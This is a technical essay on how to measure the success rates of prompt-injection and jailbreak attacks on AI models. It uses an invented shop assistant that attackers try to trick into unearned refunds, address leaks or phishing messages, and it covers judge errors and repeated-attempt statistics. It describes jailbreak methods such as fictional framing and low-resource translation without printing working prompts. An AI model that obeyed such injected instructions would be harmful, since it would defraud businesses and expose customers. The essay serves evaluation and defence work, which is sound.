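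The measured success rate against a defence can also vary widely with the attack used. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

Commercial products are also becoming adaptive. According to Help Net Security, Novee's agent reads an application's documentation and queries its interfaces before it attacks, then tailors its tests to what it has learned. Such an agent might discover by itself that the shop's refunds depend on the warehouse record. But the shop would learn little from comparing a run before an update to its assistant with a run after it, because the agent's attacks would change too. An adaptive attacker's success also depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

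The shop therefore has to choose between a test that repeats well and one that resembles a real attack. No setting in a testing product removes this conflict, because an attack that adapts to the target has to change when the target's answers change. But the shop can use the two kinds of test for different purposes, or let people adapt the attacks once and then reuse them unchanged.

### A frozen set of attacks from 947 people

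The b3 benchmark uses the second approach. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) built ten imaginary applications, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into a game. They recruited 947 people, assigned each player one of seven models at random, and showed them a score after every attack so they could improve. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (about 6%) succeeded.

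An attack that succeeded once may have done so by chance. The researchers therefore sent all the successful attacks to all seven models again, averaged the scores, and kept the seven with the highest averages for each application and level of defence. This left 210 attacks, which they used to test 31 models, sending each attack five times.

The benchmark also avoids having to replay conversations. Each test holds fixed everything the model has read up to one moment in the application's work, inserts the attack and scores the next output. This makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't measure how likely the application is to reach that moment. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for poisoned documents.

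They calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the five repeats while keeping the attacks the same, so the intervals cover replay variance but not attack variance. To see how much the choice of attacks mattered, they ranked the models again with other selections, including one three times as large, and most of the ranking stayed the same. Attack quality had the largest effect. In another check, they had a model rewrite the attacks for new applications and then back again for the original ones. The new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical order.

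This is a fairly good compromise. People wrote the attacks for particular applications and adapted them to the responses they saw, and anyone who has the set can send it again unchanged. The researchers withheld the strongest attacks from the public, partly for ethical reasons and partly to make it harder for model providers to tune their models to the benchmark. This should slow the ageing, but it leaves outsiders with a much weaker set, whose attacks score 0.18 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.56 for the best 210.

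The attacks are still fixed, though. They were adapted to seven models that were available in 2025, and the selection favours attacks that work on many models over attacks that exploit a weakness of one. One of the ten applications is a shopping assistant that can arrange refunds, but the attacker's goal there is to get a list of its tools. The shop might use a good score on b3 to help choose a model, but it couldn't learn from that score whether a stranger can get a refund for an order that nobody returned.

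### The argument that variation is useful

Some vendors present variation as an advantage. In *FAQ*, written for the security product Xint, Leano (2026) argues that a scanner which explores a little differently each time covers more ground with every scan, while a deterministic one keeps missing the same things. Leano says the core findings stay about 60% to 70% the same, or more, but gives no supporting data.

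Repeating an attack campaign makes it more likely to find a given flaw. If one campaign has a 20% chance of finding it, five independent campaigns have a 67% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models on 50 publicly known flaws, ten times each, and the best model's expected total for a single run was only 26.7 flaws. The researchers deliberately chose flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, so the share found in one run is probably higher for typical flaws. Still, one clean report from such a tool is weak evidence that the code is sound.

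*The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned the same version of Pillow, a widely used image library, ten times with a model-driven tool. The scans reported between 125 and 147 findings. A core of findings stayed stable, while the rest changed from scan to scan. More scans kept adding to the combined list of findings, each of which someone has to check, but the paper warns that the number of real flaws found need not grow in proportion.

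Repeating a scan also doesn't reveal flaws that every run misses. In the largest application in Snyk's study, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort gave perfectly stable results over five scans, but all five missed every path-traversal flaw on the reference list. Such flaws let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Leano suggests that the customer can consider the level of security stable once repeated scans find nothing, but that holds only for flaws the tool has a reasonable chance of finding.

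Attackers that learn from their successes can become less varied over time. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an attacking model over repeated rounds. By round 12, its attacks for the same goal were 37% to 39% less spread out in meaning than at the start, in all three runs, while its success rate had risen. Later campaigns from such an attacker may therefore mostly repeat earlier ones. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause by changing parts of the training, but ran each variant only once. It notes that the differences it found may be ordinary variation between runs.

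Variation helps testers find flaws but makes their results harder to compare. The shop can do both if it runs an adaptive attacker from time to time, saves all the single-turn attacks, and replays a fixed selection of them before and after each change. It should first replay the saved attacks several times to choose that selection, as was done for b3, because an email that got a refund once may have had only a one-in-ten chance of working. It also has to keep the replay results separate from the adaptive attacker's results. If five campaigns in spring found nine ways to get a refund and one campaign in autumn found four, the assistant may not have improved, because the autumn test made fewer attempts.

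## How a tester decides whether an attack succeeded

The last two sections assumed that the tester knew which attempts had worked. In a real campaign a judge decides this, and it can count a failed attempt as a success (a false positive) or a successful attempt as a failure (a false negative). Most attacks on a reasonably secure application fail, so even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can report more false successes than real ones.

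### Five kinds of judge

Word matching needs fewer resources than any other method. For the phishing goal, a program can look for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every reply without one as a success. It would therefore count "Your order is on its way" as a successful attack. Word matching always gives the same verdict on the same text, but small differences in wording can make that verdict wrong. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A judge in the scanner Giskard treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it missed a reply offering to write unethical content. A judge in garak, another scanner, missed a success because the reply lacked a colon that the judge required.

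A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each reply a score, and the tester chooses the score above which a reply counts as a success. A classifier trained on harmful text may recognise a phishing message that a list of phrases would miss. It is useless for the refund goal, because a polite note confirming a refund reads the same whether or not the customer returned the order.

A language model can also judge replies by written criteria. For the shop, these might say that an attempt succeeds if the reply contains a finished message asking the recipient for a password. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use a published set of criteria called StrongREJECT. The judging model decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is:

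score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A phishing message rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which is a success if the threshold is "above 0.5". The same message rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5, which is a failure. One point in one rating can change the verdict, and the judging model is instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A judging model can also misapply its criteria. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target gave two answers, first a refusal and then the advice the attacker wanted. The judge identified the advice but classified the attempt as a failure because it treated any refusal as a failure. A judging model may also give different verdicts on identical replies, as happened in Larsen's study of refusals.

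A human judge can understand context that the other judges miss, but is slow and expensive, and still needs a definition of success. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or unconvincing replies. A phishing message that would fool nobody therefore counts as a success under the first definition but probably as a failure under the second. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, two judges can disagree without either being wrong, because they define success differently.

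The last kind of judge checks what actually happened. For refunds, this means comparing the payment log with the warehouse record. For the address goal, the tester can put a secret marker, such as an invented street name, in another customer's record and search for that name in everything the assistant sends out.

### How judge errors change the success rate

Let α be the true success probability. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes.

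An attempt can enter the report as a success in two ways. It can succeed and the judge recognises this, which has probability TPR × α. Or it can fail and the judge gets it wrong, which has probability FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives the attack success rate that the report will show on average:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The formula appears in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It applies when the ASR is a share of single attempts and the judge's error rates are the same for every attempt.

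Suppose that α is 2%, the judge recognises 90% of real successes, and it wrongly counts 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the average result is:

| | Judge counts a success | Judge counts a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attack failed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The report shows an ASR of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 reported successes (73%) are false. The judge still classified 949 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, an accuracy of about 95%. A judge that called every attempt a failure would be right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when attacks rarely succeed.

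If the shop's developer then blocks every attack, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5%, because the judge still counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. A shop that demands a reported rate of zero would keep looking for a flaw that no longer exists.

Judge errors can also make the rate too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is FPR / (1 − TPR + FPR), which is one third for this judge. An assistant that gives in 60% of the time would get a reported rate of 56%, so it would look safer than it is.

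False positives matter even more when a single success counts as achieving the goal. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, ten failed attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the judge's errors are independent. A report like garak's, which marks a probe FAIL after a single hit, would then show a failure where there is none. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. Against one small model, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers removed the estimated false positives.

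An adaptive attacker that rewrites its email until the judge reports a success may stop at a reply that the judge has wrongly counted as one. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final score where possible, although in their own study one model both guided two of the attacks and scored the results.

### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for α gives an estimate of the true success probability:

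α̂ = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

The tester rarely knows the error rates and has to estimate them. People label a sample of responses, called the calibration set, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. These estimates are uncertain too, so the corrected rate has more than one source of error. With *n* attempts in the campaign, *m₁* labelled successes and *m₀* labelled failures, its variance is approximately

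Var(α̂) = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α̂)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α̂²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term in the square brackets comes from the limited number of attempts, and the other two come from the limited number of labels.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 attempts and people label 200 failures and 50 successes. The standard deviation of the corrected rate is then 2.0 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false positive rate, so running a million attempts would only reduce the standard deviation to 1.8 points. Keeping the 1,000 attempts but labelling 2,000 failures would reduce it to 1.1 points.

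When success is rare, testers should therefore label mostly failures. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the judge's apparent error rates to decide how to divide the rest. Real successes can be hard to find, since a random sample of 250 responses contains only about five if the true rate is 2%.

A tester who labels only the responses the judge flagged can measure the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real, but not how many successes it missed. In the example, the precision is 18 out of 67, and multiplying the ASR by it removes the false positives and gives 1.8%. That figure still leaves out the two successes the judge missed, which are among the responses the tester didn't label.

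The correction becomes unreliable if the judge can barely tell success from failure, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates. Dividing by 0.1 instead of 0.85 makes the same error 8.5 times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example, in which Mistral Large marked another model's answers to biology exam questions. The difference between its true and false positive rates was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The same arithmetic applies when a judge marks attacks.

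The estimate can be negative. If the campaign's measured ASR is 3% and the FPR is 5%, the corrected rate is −2.4%. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at zero. A negative estimate may be due to chance, or the assumed FPR may be wrong for this target.

An FPR measured on another target can be more misleading, because the result may look precise. Suppose the shop measures its judge on the old version of the assistant and finds a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The new version lowers the true success probability from 2% to 1%, but it refuses in an unusual way, which raises the judge's FPR to 10%. The new version's ASR is 10.8%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 6.8%. The assistant therefore appears more than three times as vulnerable as before, although attacks now succeed half as often.

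Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology test. When error rates measured on one model were applied to both, the comparison clearly favoured the wrong model. In simulations where the judge was weak and much less accurate on one model than on the other, the correction moved the comparison further from the truth. Lee and colleagues show that error rates from one target can safely be reused for another if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is really a success or a failure. The tester needs labels from both targets to check this, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

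### Equal accuracy, different results

Some testers might accept a judge if it is equally accurate on both targets they want to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues show why this is not enough. In their example, attacks on two targets really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. The error rates that produce these results follow from the formula:

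| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes counted as successes (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Real failures counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

On target A the judge mostly errs by missing successful attacks, and on target B it mostly errs by counting failed attacks as successes. Its accuracy is the same on both targets, but its errors lower the measured ASR on A and raise it on B. Repeating the campaign doesn't correct this, because more attempts only bring the measured rates closer to 46% and 60%.

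Differences in style may be enough to make one assistant look less safe than another. If the shop's old assistant refuses with "I can't help with that" and the new one refuses by changing the subject, word matching will rate the new one as less safe, although neither writes phishing messages. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often classified a style of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made such errors on other models. The same can happen when a tester compares attacks, since an attack that confuses the target may produce more garbled replies that a judge wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and publishing the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method.

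*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how much judges vary, using 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models. The comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain harmful requests, one widely used classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign of correctness, because on several kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

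These figures don't show how accurate the judges would be in an ordinary campaign, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The study also can't show how many successes the first judge missed. It's unclear how often the first judge was right, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what those counts imply. The paper's evidence that judges behave differently on different targets is stronger than its headline claim that they do little better than chance.

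### What happens when someone changes the judge

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu published the first hands-on comparison of judges in open-source scanners. They tested garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models and labelled 1,045 responses by hand. All four tools made mistakes. Garak had the largest error in detecting successful attacks, at 37%, while the language models that PyRIT and Giskard used as judges were more reliable overall. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the error in ordinary use may have been higher. All four tools have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to current versions, but the study showed early on that a scanner's success rate needs checking.

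In *When Scanners Lie*, a second Fujitsu study, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much garak's results depend on the judge. They ran garak 0.13.2, in which 82% of the built-in judges use fixed rules such as word matching. They sent attacks from 25 categories to three models at temperature 0, repeated each scan three times, and saved about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges and Grok-4.1, a language model with one general set of criteria, both scored these saved responses, so neither the target nor the attacks could explain a difference in their verdicts.

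The researchers called a category unstable if the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of its responses, and 22 of the 25 categories exceeded that threshold. The threshold is low, but the judges disagreed on more than half of the responses in six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the categories.

To determine which judge was wrong when they disagreed, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, run a series of checks on each response from the unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with this verifier 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with another language model. To check the verifier, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses, and it agreed with 93% of those labels. That is encouraging, but one person's labels are limited evidence for 22 categories, and Grok and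 GPT-5.2 may share mistakes that word matching doesn't make.

In the category with 97% disagreement, garak's judge agreed with the verifier on only 2% of the responses. Careless errors are unlikely to explain such a complete mismatch, so the two probably used opposite criteria for success. In another category, no judge agreed with the verifier on more than 63% of responses. Erez and colleagues suggest that the success criterion may be unclear in such cases and that the tester should refine the test or drop it.

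They propose replacing garak's judges only where a language model does better. In four of the 22 categories, a rule-based judge agreed with the verifier more often than Grok did. Starting with the replacements that brought the largest gains, they raised overall agreement from 72% to 82% for an extra $0.15 per scan, and to 89% for $1.66. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25 and gave slightly worse results than replacing 17. The researchers chose the order using the same responses on which they measured the improvement, so other testers should expect a slightly smaller one. A majority vote of three language models was no better than Grok alone.

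Nguyen and colleagues, who also varied the number of attempts, give the most striking example of what the choice of judge can do. They ran eight attacks against three small open models on 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results by word matching, with a trained classifier, and with the language model Qwen3-30B using StrongREJECT's criteria. One of the attacks translates the request into a language with little training data. Its results over 150 combinations of request and model were:

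| Judge | Goals counted as achieved | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 of 150 | 62.7% |
| Language model with criteria | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Reading the replies explained much of the difference. In 31 of 50 final replies, one model, Vicuna, only translated the request back into English. Word matching counted these replies as successes because they contained no refusal. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 replies as successes, so at least 21 of those were only translations.

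The language model can also be more lenient than the classifier. For an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story, it found 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier found none. Nobody had checked the language model's verdicts against systematic human labels, so its 2.7% may not be the true rate either. The judges also didn't always score the same reply. The attack produced several replies per request, and word matching needed only one without a refusal, while the classifier scored one reply that another model had picked. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the study chose the replies, but a translated request is still not a successful attack.

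### What checks of actual outcomes can and cannot settle

For the refund goal, the shop can avoid most of these problems by checking the payment log. The assistant's text then no longer affects the verdict, so the shop can compare two versions of the assistant without measuring new error rates for each. The shop also doesn't need a second language model whose behaviour may change.

The check can still miss a successful attack. If the assistant gives the attacker a voucher instead of a refund, the payment log won't show it. If the warehouse logs the return after the attack but before the check runs, an unearned refund looks legitimate. The tester should therefore list every way the money could leave and save the warehouse record as it stood when the assistant acted.

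The tester also has to decide which outcome counts as a successful attack. Suppose the hostile email gets the assistant to request a refund, but the refund tool refuses because no return is on record. The shop has lost nothing, so the attack failed against the application as a whole. It did manipulate the model, though, and a developer would want to know that in case someone later removes the tool's check. The log should record the assistant's request and the tool's refusal separately.

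Secret markers work well when the attacker needs the exact text. A program can search for an invented street name with almost no false positives, as long as it searches only what reaches the attacker and not the shop's internal records. Partial or altered leaks are harder to detect. The assistant might reveal the customer's town and the first letter of the street, or spell the name backwards, and an exact search would miss both. It might also summarise the developer's instructions accurately without repeating a marker hidden in them. The tester can search for some variations, but a looser search produces more false positives. Someone also has to decide how much of an address must be revealed for the attack to count as a success.

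For harmful advice, there may be no outcome to check. If the assistant writes a phishing message, the test ends before anyone receives it. With a simple rule, the tester can confirm that the message contains a link or asks for a password, but not that it would deceive a customer. Nguyen and colleagues note that the right definition of success depends on the harm. Instructions for a harmful activity may need to be correct and usable to count, whereas harassing text can be enough on its own.

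The shop therefore needs more than one way to judge attacks. It can use the payment log for refunds and a marker for addresses, with a person reading a sample of the replies for partial leaks. For phishing messages, it can use a language model with written criteria and have people label some of the replies the model flags and some it doesn't. The report should show these results separately, because a combined success rate would mix refunds the shop actually paid with messages a model classified as convincing.

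## How attempts are turned into a success rate

Even when the judge scores every attempt correctly, the tester has to combine the scores into a rate. In the shop's invented campaign, the attack success rate was 10% counted by attempts and 50% counted by goals. Making more attempts per goal would leave the first rate at roughly 10% but could raise the second above 50%. How far it rises depends on whether the successes are spread over many goals or concentrated in a few, which neither rate shows.

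### One attempt, or at least one success in many

The one-shot rate is the success rate when each goal gets one attempt. The any-of-K rate is the share of goals for which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a goal has the same success probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *K* fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

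An email that gets a refund 30% of the time will get at least one in five tries 83% of the time.

The formula applies to a single goal. For a set of goals, the tester has to use each goal's own *p* and then average the results. Using the average *p* instead can give a badly wrong answer, as three imaginary assistants show. Each faces 100 goals, and each has a one-shot rate of 1%:

| Success probabilities of the 100 goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
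|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% for ten goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% for one goal, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A persistent attacker achieves 63 goals against the assistant that is slightly weak on every goal, but only one against the assistant that fails completely on a single goal. Both assistants have the same expected success rate when each goal is attempted once. If the attempts at each goal are independent, the any-of-K rate lies between the one-shot rate and the formula's result for the average *p*. With 100 attempts per goal and an average *p* of 1%, it can be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

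An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from earlier ones. Suppose the first email always fails, but the reply always reveals enough for the second to succeed. Half of all attempts succeed, so the formula, which assumes independence, gives a 75% chance of at least one success in two attempts, while the actual chance is 100%.

A tester who has made *n* attempts at a goal, *c* of them successful, can estimate the any-of-k rate for any smaller number *k* without running more. The estimate is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include a success:

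any-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The refund goal succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its estimated any-of-2 rate is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reporting a curve of success rate against number of attempts, found by averaging over the goals for each *k*. The curve stops at *n* because the success rate for a hundred attempts can't be measured directly from ten.

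Some benchmarks instead report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, reports it alongside the share of successful attacks. Switching from the any-of-K rate to pass^k can reverse a ranking. In *Bank-World* (2026), models tried 25 banking tasks eight times each. A Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 every time. Those were ordinary tasks, which a customer wants completed every time. An application under attack has to resist every attempt, and the share of attack goals for which it does is 100% minus the any-of-K rate.

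Many attackers stop as soon as they succeed, which distorts the share of attempts that succeed. For example, if every attempt at one goal succeeds and every attempt at another fails, an attacker that makes ten attempts at each succeeds in 10 of 20, or 50%. An attacker with the same limit that stops at its first success on each goal succeeds in 1 of 11, or 9%. The any-of-10 rate is 50% in both cases.

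### One response against the best of 392

Published comparisons have mixed these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with the established method GCG. Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates on Meta's Llama 2 13B of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

For GCG, the researchers generated one response per request. For their own method, they tried 49 settings for how the model samples tokens and generated eight responses with each, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge scored that one. The method therefore had up to 392 chances per request. The scoring model could overlook a successful response, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this made only a modest difference. A request with a 1% chance of success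 per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test could have given GCG 392 chances too, since its search had produced 500 versions of each attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, and added temperatures above the original maximum of 1. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. The success probability fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. This barely changed the average but spread the successes over more requests, as in the assistant that is slightly weak everywhere.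 For the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

They also sent 160 plain requests from another published comparison to the 7B model, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in that comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a safe model might well answer them. Still, an attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat sending the plain request 50 times.

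Some papers use "Top-1" for the any-of-K rate, and others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. Suppose a tester tries three email templates on ten goals. Template A achieves goals 1 and 2, template B achieves goals 2 and 3, and template C achieves goal 4. The any-of-K rate is 40%, because at least one template works for four of the ten goals, but the best single template has a rate of 20%. Choosing the best template using the same goals that produce its reported rate can also inflate that rate, because part of the template's lead may be luck.

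### A reversed ranking and a hundred repeats

Nguyen and colleagues show how the number of attempts can affect a ranking. They compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna, a small open model, using 50 harmful requests and a language model as the judge. One jailbreak wraps the request in a fictional story, and the other rewrites it over several rounds.

| | First set-up | Success | Second set-up | Success |
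|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 percentage points in the first set-up and trailed by 50 in the second. Part of the change may come from fewer starting points, since a single search explores fewer ideas than five. Rewriting also takes more effort per response, because it needs extra calls to a model. The researchers ran each set-up only once and don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

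The fictional story's results also show that the formula overestimates success over repeated attempts. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, at least one of five responses would have succeeded for 85% of the requests. The measured figure was 66%, as one would expect if the story works well for some requests and hardly ever for others.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. In their main test, with one response per request, all three judges had counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, word matching counted at least one success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80% and the language model for 50%. An informal review by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing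 words from the request.

If the 50% is accurate and every request has the same chance of success, a success probability of only 0.7% per response would explain it. A test of one response per request would then find no successes 71% of the time. The single-response result of zero was therefore compatible with a model that complies with half the requests when asked repeatedly.

All of these experiments used small or older open models. They are good evidence of how success rates change with the number of attempts, but they don't show how secure current products are.

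### Prompt injection in newer models, by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with 1,130 prompt injections from a public competition, spread over 28 scenarios such as stealing private data or making an unwanted payment. It gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

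Older Claude models have comparable figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The last column below shows what the formula predicts if every attempt has the one-attempt success probability:

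| Model | 1 attempt | Number of attempts (K) | Measured within K | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The rows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against the others. The rows from the Opus 5 card may not be directly comparable with each other either, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

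In every row, the formula predicts more successes than the test found. Rounding could explain much of the gap for Opus 5, but not for the models further down. For Opus 4.5, the gap is small at 10 attempts and very large at 100, because by then the attacker has already succeeded in the easy cases and is left with those that almost never work. A buyer who knows only the one-attempt rate of 4.7% can't calculate the rate for 100 attempts, so someone has to measure it.

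The figures for Opus 4.6 may also look more precise than they are. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, which matches 8 out of 14, and 78.6% matches 11 out of 14. The computer-use test in the later Opus 5 card has 14 scenarios, so these percentages probably also come from 14 scenarios.

That later card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In two of the tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts, and without extra safeguards:

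| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all scenarios were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Almost the same share of attempts succeeded in both tests, but the attacker succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios (13) and only one of the computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, so the developer has one specific problem to fix in the computer-use test.

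The two rates can move in opposite directions. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, a safeguard that inspects incoming data lowered the share of coding attempts that succeeded from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Readers can easily mistake the share of attacks that succeed for the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. In an earlier account of its browser defences, Anthropic reports a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the chance of success within 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that chance could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%. Because this attacker was adaptive, it could be higher still.

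Other developers publish less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, where higher is better. The score covers known attacks on one kind of connection to outside data. Subtracting it from 1 gives a failure rate of 3.7%. This can't be meaningfully compared with the 3.70% of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, because that test used attacks that professional testers had adapted, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. VentureBeat reports that Google and Meta gave no such figure in their cards.

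CAISI's *Technical Blog*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first published in January 2025, describes prompt injections against an agent running on an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed widely. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the 80% again suggests that in some cases almost every attempt failed.

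CAISI considers repeated attempts more realistic where an attacker can easily retry. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. For the shop, the right *K* depends on how many strange emails one person can send before somebody notices. If the shop blocks a sender after three, the any-of-3 rate is a better guide than the any-of-200 rate, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

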